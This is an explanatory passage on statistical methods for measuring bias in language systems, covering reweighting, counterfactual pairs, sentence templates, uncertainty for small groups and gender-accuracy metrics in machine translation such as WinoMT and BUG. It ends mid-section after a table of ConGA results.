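The weights in the last column come from a method that can correct several properties at once. The weights of the feminine passages must add up to the same total as those of the masculine passages. The two totals must also match among passages with exactly three names, exactly four names and so on, and among passages where the correct name is the closest, the second closest and so on. No weight may be negative, because a wrong answer would then raise a system's score.

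Many sets of weights meet these conditions. Kocijan and colleagues choose the one that minimises

sum of max(wᵢ, wⱼ) over all pairs of passages i and j of the same gender

where w is a passage's weight. Because each gender's total is fixed, this sum is smallest when the weights are as equal as the conditions allow. That limits how much the weighting can distort other properties, which nobody has listed.

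Kocijan and colleagues calculate that balancing both properties by removing passages would leave less than 70% of the test set, and balancing each further property would probably remove more. Weighting keeps nearly all the passages but relies heavily on a few unusual ones. Nine masculine passages had weights above 4, and the largest weight was 9.72. Excluding passages with more than 15 names, or with the correct name in fifth place or later, left 1,670 passages and mostly solved this problem.

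Kocijan and colleagues then applied the weights to 16 real coreference systems, and the ratios barely changed. The largest change was 0.03, from 0.93 to 0.90, which slightly widened that system's gap. The number and distance of the names therefore don't explain the gaps that these systems showed on GAP. The ratios changed more for the older type of neural network, which processes text word by word, than for the newer transformer models. A passage's difficulty depends on the system, and a property that makes a crude rule fail may hardly affect a better model.

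Groups should match in difficulty as well as in number, but an evaluator still has to decide which differences to remove. Kocijan and colleagues give the example of words that a system has never seen. Feminine passages might contain more of these words if the system's training text was mostly about men. Using weights to remove this difference would hide a real effect of the training data, so they want it left in the measurement.

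### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair avoids most of the matching problem, because both versions have the same number of names in the same places. *Counter-GAP* (Xie, Kocijan and colleagues, 2023) built a set of such pairs from 1,575 books of fiction. It used passages with an ambiguous pronoun, two men's names and two women's names, and turned each into a group of four versions. One is the original, and another swaps the two men's names with each other and the two women's names with each other. The other two swap the men's names with the women's and change words such as "he" and "gentleman" to match.

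The same model, SpanBERT-large, gave different gaps on three test sets:

| Test set | Accuracy, feminine | Accuracy, masculine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP (Wikipedia) | 79.80% | 85.10% | −5.30 |
| Original fiction passages | 78.44% | 75.25% | +3.19 |
| Fiction passages with their swapped versions | 75.40% | 77.25% | −1.85 |

GAP and the paired set contain different kinds of text, so pairing alone may not explain the difference between their gaps. The two fiction sets are a better comparison because they use the same books. Adding the swapped versions to the fiction set turned an apparent advantage for women into a small, statistically significant advantage for men. But the original fiction set has only about 500 passages for each gender, so its gap of 3.19 points is only 1.2 standard errors from zero and could be due to chance.

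Even with paired passages, average accuracy can hide a model's sensitivity to gender. If a model succeeds only on the masculine version of one passage and only on the feminine version of another, its average accuracy is the same for both genders. Xie and colleagues therefore also count how often a model is right on one version of a passage and wrong on another. BERT-large's accuracy differed by only half a point between the genders, which wasn't significant. But the model was right on one version and wrong on the other in 12.6% of comparisons across genders, compared with 10.3% of comparisons within a gender, a significant difference of 2.3 points.

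Exchanging names within a gender was enough to produce the 10.3%. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) gives a simpler example, using a model that scored the toxicity of "I hate" followed by a celebrity's name. The score was 0.90 for Justin Timberlake, 0.80 for Katy Perry and 0.69 for Rihanna. The gap between the two women's scores is slightly larger than the gap between Perry's and Timberlake's. A single pair of names therefore can't isolate the effect of gender, and an evaluator needs many names for each group to estimate the variation within it.

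Some swaps also change the right answer. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) describe a toxicity classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Both sentences are harmless, so this difference is a fault. But different scores may be correct for "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", because people use the first as an insult. Garg and colleagues call such cases *asymmetric counterfactuals*, and warn that requiring equal scores for them could harm the more vulnerable group.

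They suspect that asymmetric cases are rarer when the original comment is harmless, so they analyse harmless and toxic comments separately and concentrate on the harmless ones. Xie and colleagues instead had three annotators label every version, and discarded all four versions of a passage if the majority answers differed or if any version contradicted common sense. They chose fiction because swapping genders in Wikipedia articles would often produce false statements about real people. They also removed passages about real people and finally balanced the set by gender, which left 1,002 of the 2,585 original passages.

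Mechanical swaps also miss differences that involve more than one word. Garg and colleagues point out that the counterpart of a sentence about Christians going to church is one about Jews going to temple. Replacing only the name of the religion produces a sentence that few people would write, and the oddness may affect the model's output. Xie and colleagues note that swaps in other languages, such as French and Italian, would need extra rules for grammatical gender.

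A system can pass a counterfactual test and still serve one group worse. If people write about two groups in entirely different contexts, a classifier could give both texts in every pair the same label but be right only in the contexts typical of one group. Garg and colleagues also describe the reverse, a classifier that is right on every real text but would make errors if the groups' names were swapped, so it satisfies equalized odds but fails the counterfactual test. Counterfactual pairs therefore complement a comparison on the texts that people actually write.

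### Sentence templates

Some groups appear in hardly any real examples, which leaves little to balance. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied a classifier of toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifier gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but in only 0.5% of all training comments. If the paper's ordinary test set of 31,866 comments had the same proportions, about 160 comments would contain the word, and more than half of those would be toxic. Much rarer words, such as "bisexual", would appear in about ten comments.

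One way to build a balanced test set is to write sentence templates with a gap for an identity term. Whatever the term, "I am ___" is harmless and "I hate all ___" is toxic. One set made by filling such templates from a list of terms has 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same mix of toxic and harmless sentences, and the labels follow from the templates, so annotators' prejudices can't affect them.

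This design also protects measures that depend on the test set's composition. Dixon and colleagues used *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For their *pinned AUC*, they mixed the sentences containing one term with an equal number from the whole set and calculated the AUC of the mixture. A lower value for one term than for others would suggest that the classifier handles sentences with that term worse.

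In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) unbalanced a test set by randomly removing half of the harmless sentences containing "gay". Averaged over 100 repetitions, the pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, so the same classifier looked less biased. This happened because its main fault was giving high scores to harmless sentences with this word, and the smaller set had fewer of them.

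*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), by the same team, proposes measures that avoid the problem. One compares harmless sentences that mention a group with toxic sentences that don't. Another compares toxic sentences that mention the group with harmless ones that don't, and a third compares toxic and harmless sentences that all mention the group. Each measure fixes whether its toxic and harmless sentences mention the group, so the ratio of toxic to harmless sentences doesn't change its expected value.

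On the templates, the first of these measures was 0.43 for "homosexual" in an early version of Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier, so a harmless sentence with this word was more likely than not to get a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without it. The measure was 0.91 in a later version trained on additional harmless examples.

To go beyond templates, Borkan and colleagues also released 1.8 million real comments with toxicity labels. Human raters marked the identities mentioned in 450,000 of them. The raters could recognise phrases such as "same-sex marriage" or "people who do not believe in any god", which a search for a fixed list of words would miss. Both versions of the classifier showed more bias on these comments than on the templates, although the worst-affected groups were largely the same. The later version was clearly better on short comments, but its advantage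 was much smaller across comments of all lengths. Testing only on the short, simple templates would have overstated the improvement.

Real comments have the problems that templates avoid. Of all the comments, 8% were toxic, compared with 14% of those that mention women and 28% of those that mention homosexuality. Borkan and colleagues also used earlier models to find some comments likely to mention an identity, so the set's mix isn't natural. The labels are human judgements, with the weaknesses already described for dialect.

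Bias scores also depend on the choice of templates. Orgad and Belinkov cite a comparison in which scores from different templates had little correlation. Published templates can also end up in the training data of newer models, and Zhang and colleagues raise this concern about WinoBias. Templates work best as a quick check for large faults tied to particular words, alongside real texts that show how far the faults extend.

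### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The question is what users will experience | Keep the natural mix | Report every cell, since the overall gap combines errors with the mix of cases |
| The question is about like cases, and every cell is large | Remove examples at random | Keep each label's share fixed, and average over several draws |
| The question is about like cases, and some cells are small | Reweight | State the target mix and the effective sample size |
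| The software can't use weights | Repeat examples | Calculate error bars from the number of different examples |
| A cell is empty or nearly empty | Collect more examples | Check whether the new examples are as hard as the others |
| The groups' texts differ in difficulty | Match or weight on the relevant properties | Don't remove differences that are part of the bias |
| The question is whether words that signal the group change the output | Use counterfactual pairs | Use many names, and discard swaps that change the right answer |
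| Real texts that mention the group are very rare | Use sentence templates | Confirm the findings on whatever real texts are available |

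## Small groups: how large a gap chance can produce

An unbalanced test set also has very few examples of some groups. The biographies test set contains thousands of female nurses but only about 34 female rappers, so two more mistakes would lower the measured TPR for female rappers by about 6 percentage points. Reweighting can't fix this because it adds no information about female rappers.

### The smaller cell sets the margin

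The standard error of a TPR shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. In about 95% of tests, chance moves the measured rate by less than 1.96 standard errors. For a true TPR of 70%, the margins are:

| Examples in the cell | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.2 points | ±20 points |
| 200 | 3.2 points | ±6 points |
| 2,000 | 1.0 point | ±2 points |

If the two groups consist of different people, the chance errors in their rates are independent, and the gap has the standard error

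standard error of the gap = √(women's standard error² + men's standard error²)

With 2,000 women and 20 men, the 95% margin of error on the gap is ±20.2 points. Adding another 2,000 women would narrow it only to ±20.1, while adding another 20 men would narrow it to ±14.3. If the original test showed a gap of 15 points, the true gap could plausibly be zero or as large as 35 points.

These margins are too narrow for small groups because they rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and counted how often the usual interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. If a system gets 20 out of 20 examples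 right, the formula gives a margin of zero.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for one group's accuracy, which standard software can calculate. It runs from 84% to 100% for 20 correct answers out of 20, and from 48% to 85% for 14 out of 20. For the gap between two groups, they suggest a Bayesian interval. The evaluator draws thousands of plausible true rates for each group from a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + the number of right answers and 1 + the number of wrong answers, subtracts one group's draws from the other's, and takes the middle 95% of the differences. A similar method works for F1, which isn't a simple average.

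These simple intervals also assume that the examples are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the standard error for DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled it, from 0.44 to 1.34. Test sets made from templates can have the same problem, since 1,000 sentences made from ten templates are not independent of one another.

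### Adding up absolute gaps

Chance favours women in some occupations and men in others, so these errors tend to cancel in an average of signed gaps. They can't cancel in a sum of absolute gaps, because every error then counts as a positive number. If there is no true gap, the average absolute gap is

standard error of the gap × √(2/π), or about 0.8 standard errors

If the test set for an occupation has 20 people of one gender and 2,000 of the other, and the classifier's true TPR is 70% for both, chance alone produces an average absolute TPR gap of 0.082. Over 28 such occupations, the gaps add up to an average of 2.3, even though the classifier treats women and men exactly alike.

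The TPR gaps that Orgad and Belinkov measured on the biographies also added up to about 2.4. The totals are similar because of the cell sizes chosen for this illustration, so the similarity does not show that their total, or any other published total, is noise. Most cells in the biographies are much larger. At a TPR of 70%, chance alone would produce an average absolute gap of about 6.6 points for rappers, but only 1.8 for nurses and 0.4 for professors. The measured gaps also followed each occupation's share of women, which chance would not cause.

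Chance inflates small true gaps the most. With the same standard error of 10.3 points, a true gap of 5 points would appear as an absolute gap of 9.2 on average, while a true gap of 20 would appear as 20.2. A sum of absolute gaps can therefore understate how well a debiasing method works. Even if the method removed every true gap, the total in the illustration would still average at least 2.3.

Squared gaps are easier to correct:

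expected squared gap = true gap² + standard error of the gap²

To correct for chance, an evaluator can subtract the squared standard errors from the squared gaps before averaging. For example, Lin and colleagues reported a root mean square TPR gap of 28.5 points for Llama 3.1 on a reduced set of biographies. If every gap had a standard error of 10.3 points, the corrected figure would still be 26.6. Chance alone would produce a figure of 28.5 only if the set had about five women and five men per occupation.

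### Summaries across many groups

With more than two groups, evaluators often summarise the differences in a single number, such as the range from the best group to the worst. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six summaries, including the range, the average distance from the mean and the variance. All six overstated the true differences. For the variance, they derive the size of the error:

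expected variance of measured rates = variance of true rates + average squared standard error

Suppose a system is right for 80% of people in each of 100 groups, and the test set has 50 people per group. The true variance between groups is zero, but the squared standard error of each group's measured rate is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032. The measured rates will typically have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, and the best group will beat the worst by about 28 points on average. If the same 5,000 people formed ten groups of 500, this gap would average only about 5.5 points. An evaluator could wrongly conclude that a system varies more by language than by age only because there are more languages than age groups.

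The correction subtracts the average squared standard error from the measured variance and replaces any negative result with zero. The corrected estimate is better, but calculating an interval for it is harder.

The interval is usually calculated with the *bootstrap*. The evaluator draws a new sample of the same size from each group's test results, with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. After many such draws, the middle 95% of the recalculated values form the interval. But the measured rates already contain one round of chance error, and resampling adds a second. In the example with 100 groups, the resampled rates would have an average variance of about 0.006. Subtracting 0.0032 for one round of chance error would still leave about 0.003, although the true value is zero.

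Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both rounds. They tested the method in 1,000 simulations, each with 5,000 people in 100 groups. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true variance.

| True rates and group sizes | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal rates, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
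| Unequal rates, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal rates, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

They then trained a classifier on the Adult dataset, from the 1994 American census, to predict who earned more than $50,000. The test set had over 14,000 people, but only about 0.1% of them belonged to the oldest of the eight age groups. The TPR uses only the high earners, so the groups it compares are even smaller. Without the correction, the interval for the variance in TPR excluded zero for both race and age, so both disparities looked statistically significant. With the double correction, both intervals included zero. The true rates may still differ, but this test could not rule out that they were equal.

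### How many examples a claim of bias requires

Ethayarajh found that if a coreference system is 5 points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes than on those that don't, showing that it is biased with 95% confidence takes 11,903 examples. That is 3.8 times the 3,160 examples in WinoBias, which are only enough to establish gaps of 9.75 points or more.

These figures come from Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value, given the variance and range of the individual results. For two equally large groups and a measured gap *δ*, the required number is

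n > (2σ² + 4δ/3) × ln(40) / δ²

where *σ²* is the variance of one example's contribution to the gap. In this set-up, an example contributes 0 if the system is right, and +2 or −2, depending on the group, if it is wrong. Ethayarajh assumes the largest possible variance, 4. But the variance can only be 4 if the system gets every example wrong, in which case both groups have an accuracy of zero and there is no gap.

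At 70% accuracy, the variance is about 1.2, and the same formula gives about 3,600 examples. The bound is also loose, because it has to hold for results with any distribution. In Ethayarajh's own trial on another dataset, the 95% intervals contained the true difference every time, even with only 100 examples, whereas an interval of the right width would miss about one time in 20. The standard calculation for two proportions requires fewer examples:

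| Calculation for a 5-point gap | Examples in total |
|---|---|
| Bernstein bound, largest possible variance | 11,903 |
| Bernstein bound, variance at 70% accuracy | about 3,600 |
| Standard calculation, measured gap just excludes zero | about 1,300 |
| Standard calculation, 80% power | about 2,600 |

*Power* is the chance that a test detects a gap that really exists. With 1,300 examples, a measured gap of 5 points is just large enough for its confidence interval to exclude zero. But if the true gap is 5 points, about half of such tests will measure a smaller gap and fail to detect the true one. With 2,600 examples, the test will detect it 80% of the time.

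By the standard calculation, a gap measured on WinoBias at 70% accuracy must be at least about 3.2 points to be distinguished from chance. The true threshold may be somewhat different, because the dataset's sentences reuse the same 40 occupations and aren't fully independent. Ethayarajh acknowledges that a tighter interval might exist but expects current datasets to remain too small to detect small gaps. That expectation is sound, because detecting a 2-point gap with 80% power takes about 16,000 examples.

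Those numbers assume groups of equal size. If only 9% of the nurses in a test set are men, detecting a 5-point TPR gap with 80% power takes about 8,000 nurses, of whom about 725 are men. An evaluator who can choose which nurses to add to the test set should therefore add men.

In *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) also object to the Bernstein bound. They find confidence intervals confusing to interpret and consider 11,903 examples unrealistic, but they don't examine the assumed variance. Their method estimates bias in word vectors, so it can't directly replace a test of coreference accuracy.

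Their criticism of averaging too early is more widely useful. Two correct answers out of four and ten out of 20 both give 50%, but the second result is much stronger evidence. A significance test run only on the averages can't take this into account. In their simulations of word vectors with no built-in bias, about 38% of samples had a WEAT score at least as extreme as one that had looked large. Treating the 28 occupation gaps as equally reliable is a similar mistake, because the gap for rappers is far less certain than the gap for professors.

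### Why pairs need fewer examples

A text that is difficult in one version of a counterfactual pair is usually difficult in the other too, so much of the variation between texts cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one result from the other. Miller gives the formula for two models that answer the same questions, and it applies equally to two versions of a text:

variance of the difference = variance of the first + variance of the second − 2 × their covariance

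The covariance is large if the system tends to get both versions of a text right or both wrong. In Counter-GAP, for example, BERT-large got only one version right in 12.6% of cross-gender comparisons. At that rate, about 390 independent pairs, or 780 texts, would be enough to detect a 5-point gap with 80% power. Detecting the same gap with unpaired texts would require about 2,600 texts at 70% accuracy. Pairing does not reduce the number of texts needed if the two results in a pair are unrelated.

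*meval* (2025), a toolbox for analysing performance in subgroups, distinguishes paired comparisons from ordinary group comparisons. Two models tested on the same patients produce paired results, but two groups of patients don't. The biographies of real women and men are also unpaired, so an evaluator can't use the smaller number for them.

Language models add another source of chance because they may answer the same question differently each time. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In a worked example with 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. But repetition reduces only the randomness in the model's answers. If a cell has 20 texts, the evaluator still doesn't know how the model would handle others.

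### Intersections and many comparisons

A system can perform equally well for women and men, and for young and older people, but still do worse for some combinations of gender and age. Suppose its TPR is 90% for young women and older men, but 70% for young men and older women. If the four groups are equally large, the TPR is 80% for each gender and each age group, so neither comparison shows a gap. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends evaluating combined groups as well as separate attributes, with uncertainty estimates for small groups.

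Combining attributes quickly shrinks the groups. Two genders, five racial groups and eight age groups make 80 combinations. Even in the full Adult dataset, many combinations of race and ten-year age group contain just one person. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a study of clinical prediction models, found that statistical power fell sharply as subgroups became more specific. In its simulations, the usual intervals also missed the true value too often in very small subgroups.

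Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate these limits for selection rates. If a system rejects 90% of people overall, their test can't find that a group is disadvantaged unless the group has at least 35 members, even if every member is rejected. This is because a system that ignored group membership would reject all 35 about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵).

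Ferrara and colleagues used a normal approximation when each group had at least 30 selected and 30 rejected people, and a Bayesian interval otherwise. They compared this method with a common rule that flags any selection-rate gap above 10 points. The rule flagged some small groups whose intervals included zero, and missed smaller but statistically significant gaps in large groups.

Comparing more groups also produces more false alarms. If an evaluator tests 28 independent gaps at the 5% level and none is real, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but makes real gaps in small groups even harder to detect.

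*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) instead limits the expected *share* of flagged groups that are false alarms, which suits a first search for problems. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) use the bootstrap to calculate bounds that hold for all the groups at once. An auditor can use these bounds to flag groups that the system serves badly and to certify those it serves adequately.

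Certification should require more than a non-significant gap, because otherwise developers benefit from testing as few people as possible. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes measures based on hypothesis tests that encourage developers to collect more data instead. One way to do this is to require the whole interval for the gap to lie within an acceptable range, such as −5 to +5 points. A system tested on few people will then usually fail because its interval is too wide.

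### Leaving small groups out, or borrowing from larger ones

Evaluators sometimes drop groups below a minimum size, and some rules for hiring tools allow this. Dropping them makes the estimates of the remaining gaps more precise, but nobody can see how the system treats people in the dropped groups. Lum and colleagues warn that this may further marginalise already marginalised groups. Merging several small groups into "other" keeps them in the total, but good results for one can hide bad results for another. Reporting a small group separately with a wide interval is more informative than dropping or merging it, and shows where to collect more data.

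Another option is *prediction-powered inference*, in which an automatic grader scores all the examples and humans check a random subset. Suppose the grader approves 80% of 1,000 replies to a small group of users. Humans check a random 50 of those replies and approve 74%, while the grader approves 82% of the same 50. The evaluator subtracts the 8-point difference from 80% and estimates that 72% of all the replies are good.

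In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) use human labels from other groups or tasks to recalibrate the grader, then correct its remaining errors with labels from the group being measured. Applying one average correction to every group would bias the results if the grader's errors differed between groups, for instance if it scored one dialect too low. Their method can make the intervals much narrower when human labels are scarce. It still needs enough examples from the group without human labels, so it can't make up for a lack of texts.

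Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, also adjust the estimates themselves, using a method that statisticians developed for surveys with few respondents in some areas. For each group, they combine its own result with a prediction based on all the groups:

estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × prediction

w = variance between groups / (variance between groups + squared standard error)

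Here, the variance between groups is the variation that the prediction doesn't explain. The estimate relies more on the prediction when a group's own result is less certain.

One test of the method used conversations that users had rated for satisfaction from 1 to 100, divided into 63 combinations of language model and conversation type. In the quarter of combinations with the least precise results, the average width of the 95% intervals fell from 15 points to 7. In another test, on benchmark questions, pulling the estimates towards a common average barely helped, and most of the improvement came from other information, such as how often earlier models had answered the same questions correctly.

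The method could hide a real gap in a small group. Suppose a group of 20 people has a measured TPR of 50%, the predicted TPR is 70%, and the standard deviation between groups is 5 points. The weight *w* is then 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0125), or 0.17, and the estimate is 67%. If the group's true TPR is 20 points below the prediction, the adjusted result will show a gap of only 3 points. Evaluators using the method to look for bias should therefore report the group's own result and interval next to the adjusted estimate.

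Kawano and colleagues also require a random sample in which every example has a known chance of selection. In a simulation, they oversampled replies that users had rejected, making them about twice as likely to be selected as other replies, but analysed the results as if the sample were random. As they added more replies, the estimates stayed biased and the intervals narrowed, so the intervals contained the true value less and less often.

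## Translation and coreference: gender accuracy and the mix of sentences

In the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", a coreference system has to find that "her" refers to the doctor. The English word "doctor" doesn't indicate gender, but a Spanish translation has to choose between "el doctor" (masculine) and "la doctora" (feminine). The pronoun shows that this doctor is a woman, so "el doctor" changes the meaning.

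The coreference test WinoBias consists of sentences with two occupations and one pronoun each. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", a coreference system should link "he" to the physician. According to American labour statistics, most physicians are men, so the sentence counts as *stereotypical*. Changing "he" to "she" makes it *anti-stereotypical* but doesn't change the right answer. A system that relies on stereotypes will then tend to link the pronoun to the secretary.

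Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, combined WinoBias with a similar set, Winogender, to make a translation test called WinoMT. It needs no reference translations. For the sentence about the doctor, it works like this:

1. The system translates the sentence into Spanish, and the result begins with "El doctor".
2. An alignment program matches the English words to the Spanish ones and pairs "the doctor" with "el doctor".
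3. A grammar program for Spanish reads "el doctor" as masculine.
4. The gold label, which comes from "her", is feminine, so the translation is wrong.

The test ignores the nurse and the rest of the sentence.

The alignment and grammar programs make mistakes too. Native speakers checked 100 translations per system and language, and the automatic labels matched theirs 87% of the time on average, while the speakers agreed with each other 90% of the time. Some disagreements come from the languages themselves. In Hebrew, for example, the words for a male and a female baker have the same spelling, and the Spanish "sastre" (tailor) has no feminine form.

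The measuring programs sometimes find no gender in a translation. Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky (2020), in *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020*, count these translations as errors, because leaving them out would change the ratio of men to women differently for each system, and each would then have its own test set. Counting them as errors penalises systems for failures of those programs. This matters little for Czech, German and Polish, where under 2% of translations lacked a recognisable gender, but the figure for Russian was about 13%.

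### Accuracy, ΔG and ΔS

Researchers usually report three scores on WinoMT. *Accuracy* is the share of sentences in which the translated noun has the right gender. *ΔG* is the F1 score for masculine sentences minus the F1 score for feminine ones, so a positive value favours men, the reverse of the sign used for gaps so far. For each gender,

F1 = 2 × correct translations of that gender / (sentences of that gender + translations of that gender)

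*ΔS* is the score on stereotypical sentences minus the score on anti-stereotypical ones. Stanovsky and colleagues define it with F1, while Kocmi and colleagues describe it in their results table as a difference in accuracy. The examples below use accuracy.

WinoMT has 3,888 sentences, of which 1,826 are masculine, 1,822 feminine and 240 neutral (with "they"). A stereotype label is given to 3,168 of them, split evenly between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical, and the other 720 have none.

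In 2019, four commercial systems had gender accuracies between 28.9% and 74.1% across eight languages. Microsoft Translator had the highest, for German. It did equally well on men and women overall (ΔG = 0.0), but much better when a person's gender matched the stereotype for their job, as with female nurses and male doctors, than when it didn't (ΔS = 30.2).

A low ΔS can be just as misleading. In 2020, the most accurate system for Polish had a ΔS of 27.6, while the least accurate had a ΔS of only 4.3. But the least accurate system had a ΔG of 50.3, because it translated most people as men. A system that always chooses the masculine form gets half of the stereotypical sentences and half of the anti-stereotypical sentences right, so its ΔS is zero.

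### Natural sentences with a different mix

WinoMT's sentences are short and artificial. In *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky (2021) collected natural sentences by searching Wikipedia and medical research texts for 14 grammatical patterns that link an occupation to a pronoun. Their set, BUG, is much larger than WinoMT and has a very different composition. They also drew a balanced subset from it.

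| Sentences | WinoMT | BUG | Balanced BUG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 1,826 | 82,270 | 12,922 |
| Feminine | 1,822 | 26,149 | 12,922 |
| Neutral pronoun | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Stereotypical | 1,584 | 54,009 | 12,922 |
| Anti-stereotypical | 1,584 | 29,877 | 12,922 |
| No stereotype label | 720 | 24,533 | 0 |
| Total | 3,888 | 108,419 | 25,844 |

BUG has about three masculine sentences for every feminine one, and nearly two stereotypical sentences for every anti-stereotypical one. Its labels are also less reliable. Human annotators checked a sample of 1,700 sentences and found 85% of the gender labels correct. One faulty example is about a physician who respects "her" autonomy, where "her" refers to the patient, not the physician.

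Levy and colleagues tested three translation systems on the full BUG set, in eight languages. Average accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 47.6% in earlier work, and they attribute the increase to BUG's mix of sentences. But the systems had also changed, and Czech had replaced French.

*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy on WinoMT for each combination of gender and stereotype, and these results can be used to estimate how much the mix of sentences explains. Two of the systems it covers, OPUS-MT and mBART, also appear in the BUG results, although the versions may differ. The estimate below assumes that three quarters of BUG's sentences are masculine and that, for each gender, two thirds are stereotypical.

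| English to Italian | OPUS-MT | mBART |
|---|---|---|
| WinoMT, masculine, stereotypical | 77.3% | 92.2% |
| WinoMT, masculine, anti-stereotypical | 59.1% | 71.9% |
| WinoMT, feminine, stereotypical | 34.1% | 61.0% |
| WinoMT, feminine, anti-stereotypical | 9.2% | 35.9% |
| Average with equal cells | 44.9% | 65.3% |
| Estimate with BUG's mix | 59.9% | 77.2% |
| Measured on BUG | 58.8% | 61.1% |

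For OPUS-MT, the mix of sentences accounts for almost all of the difference. For mBART, the mix predicts a large increase that didn't happen, perhaps because BUG's sentences were harder for the model or because the two studies used different versions. Levy and colleagues are probably right that the mix raised accuracy, but something else must have changed too.

### Why ΔG depends on the mix

Levy and colleagues add that ΔG and ΔS are "relative", and that their values on BUG resemble those in earlier work. This suggests that the two scores are comparable across test sets even though accuracy has shifted. But ΔG is based on F1, which includes precision, so it changes with the mix of sentences.

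Suppose a system gets the gender right for 90% of masculine sentences and 60% of feminine ones, and every error produces the other gender. The table shows the results of applying these rates to a test set with equal numbers of masculine and feminine sentences, and to one with BUG's ratio of masculine to feminine sentences.

| | 1,000 masculine, 1,000 feminine | 3,000 masculine, 1,000 feminine |
|---|---|---|
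| Masculine, translated correctly | 900 | 2,700 |
| Masculine, translated as feminine | 100 | 300 |
| Feminine, translated correctly | 600 | 600 |
| Feminine, translated as masculine | 400 | 400 |
| Accuracy | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| Masculine F1 | 78.3 | 88.5 |
| Feminine F1 | 70.6 | 63.2 |
| ΔG | 7.7 | 25.4 |
| Recall gap, masculine minus feminine | 30 points | 30 points |

ΔG has more than tripled, although the system hasn't changed. With more men in the set, more of the feminine translations are of men, so feminine precision falls from 86% to 67%. Masculine precision rises from 69% to 87%. With three feminine sentences for every masculine one, ΔG would be −15, which would seem to show a bias against men.

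Similar values of ΔG on WinoMT and BUG therefore don't indicate similar bias. On BUG's mix of sentences, a system could get a ΔG of 25 with 90% recall for men and 60% for women. On an evenly split set, with the same recall for men, its recall for women would have to fall to about 31% to produce that ΔG.

A system can have a positive ΔG on BUG without doing better on men. A system that is right for 80% of each gender has a ΔG of 19 on a 3:1 set if all its errors produce the other gender. When mBART translated BUG into Spanish, its accuracy was 62.8% and its ΔG was 20.1, but a system with that accuracy and equal recall for both genders could have a ΔG of up to about 26. The third system, M2M-100, had a ΔG between 43.9 and 55.2 in all eight languages. Equal recall can't explain values that large, so M2M-100 almost certainly did better on men.

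ΔS has a similar weakness. If 80% of a set's stereotypical sentences and 60% of its anti-stereotypical ones are masculine, a system that always outputs the masculine form has a ΔS of 20, even though the occupation has no effect on the gender it outputs. On WinoMT, where about half the sentences of each kind are masculine, its ΔS would be close to zero.

ΔG can also point the wrong way on real data. Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026), in *ConGA*, annotated the gender of every word that refers to a person in English sentences derived from TED talks, and then in Italian translations of them. The English has 356 masculine tags, 294 feminine ones and 909 ambiguous ones, such as "I" or "you" with no clue to the person's gender. For two systems, the results were:

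| | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine precision | 31.8% | 28.9% |
| Feminine precision | 49.5% | 48.6% |
| Masculine recall | 48.6% | 46.3% |
| Feminine recall | 35.4% | 29.9% |
| Masculine F1 | 38.3 | 35.5 |
| Feminine F1 | 41.3 | 36.9 |

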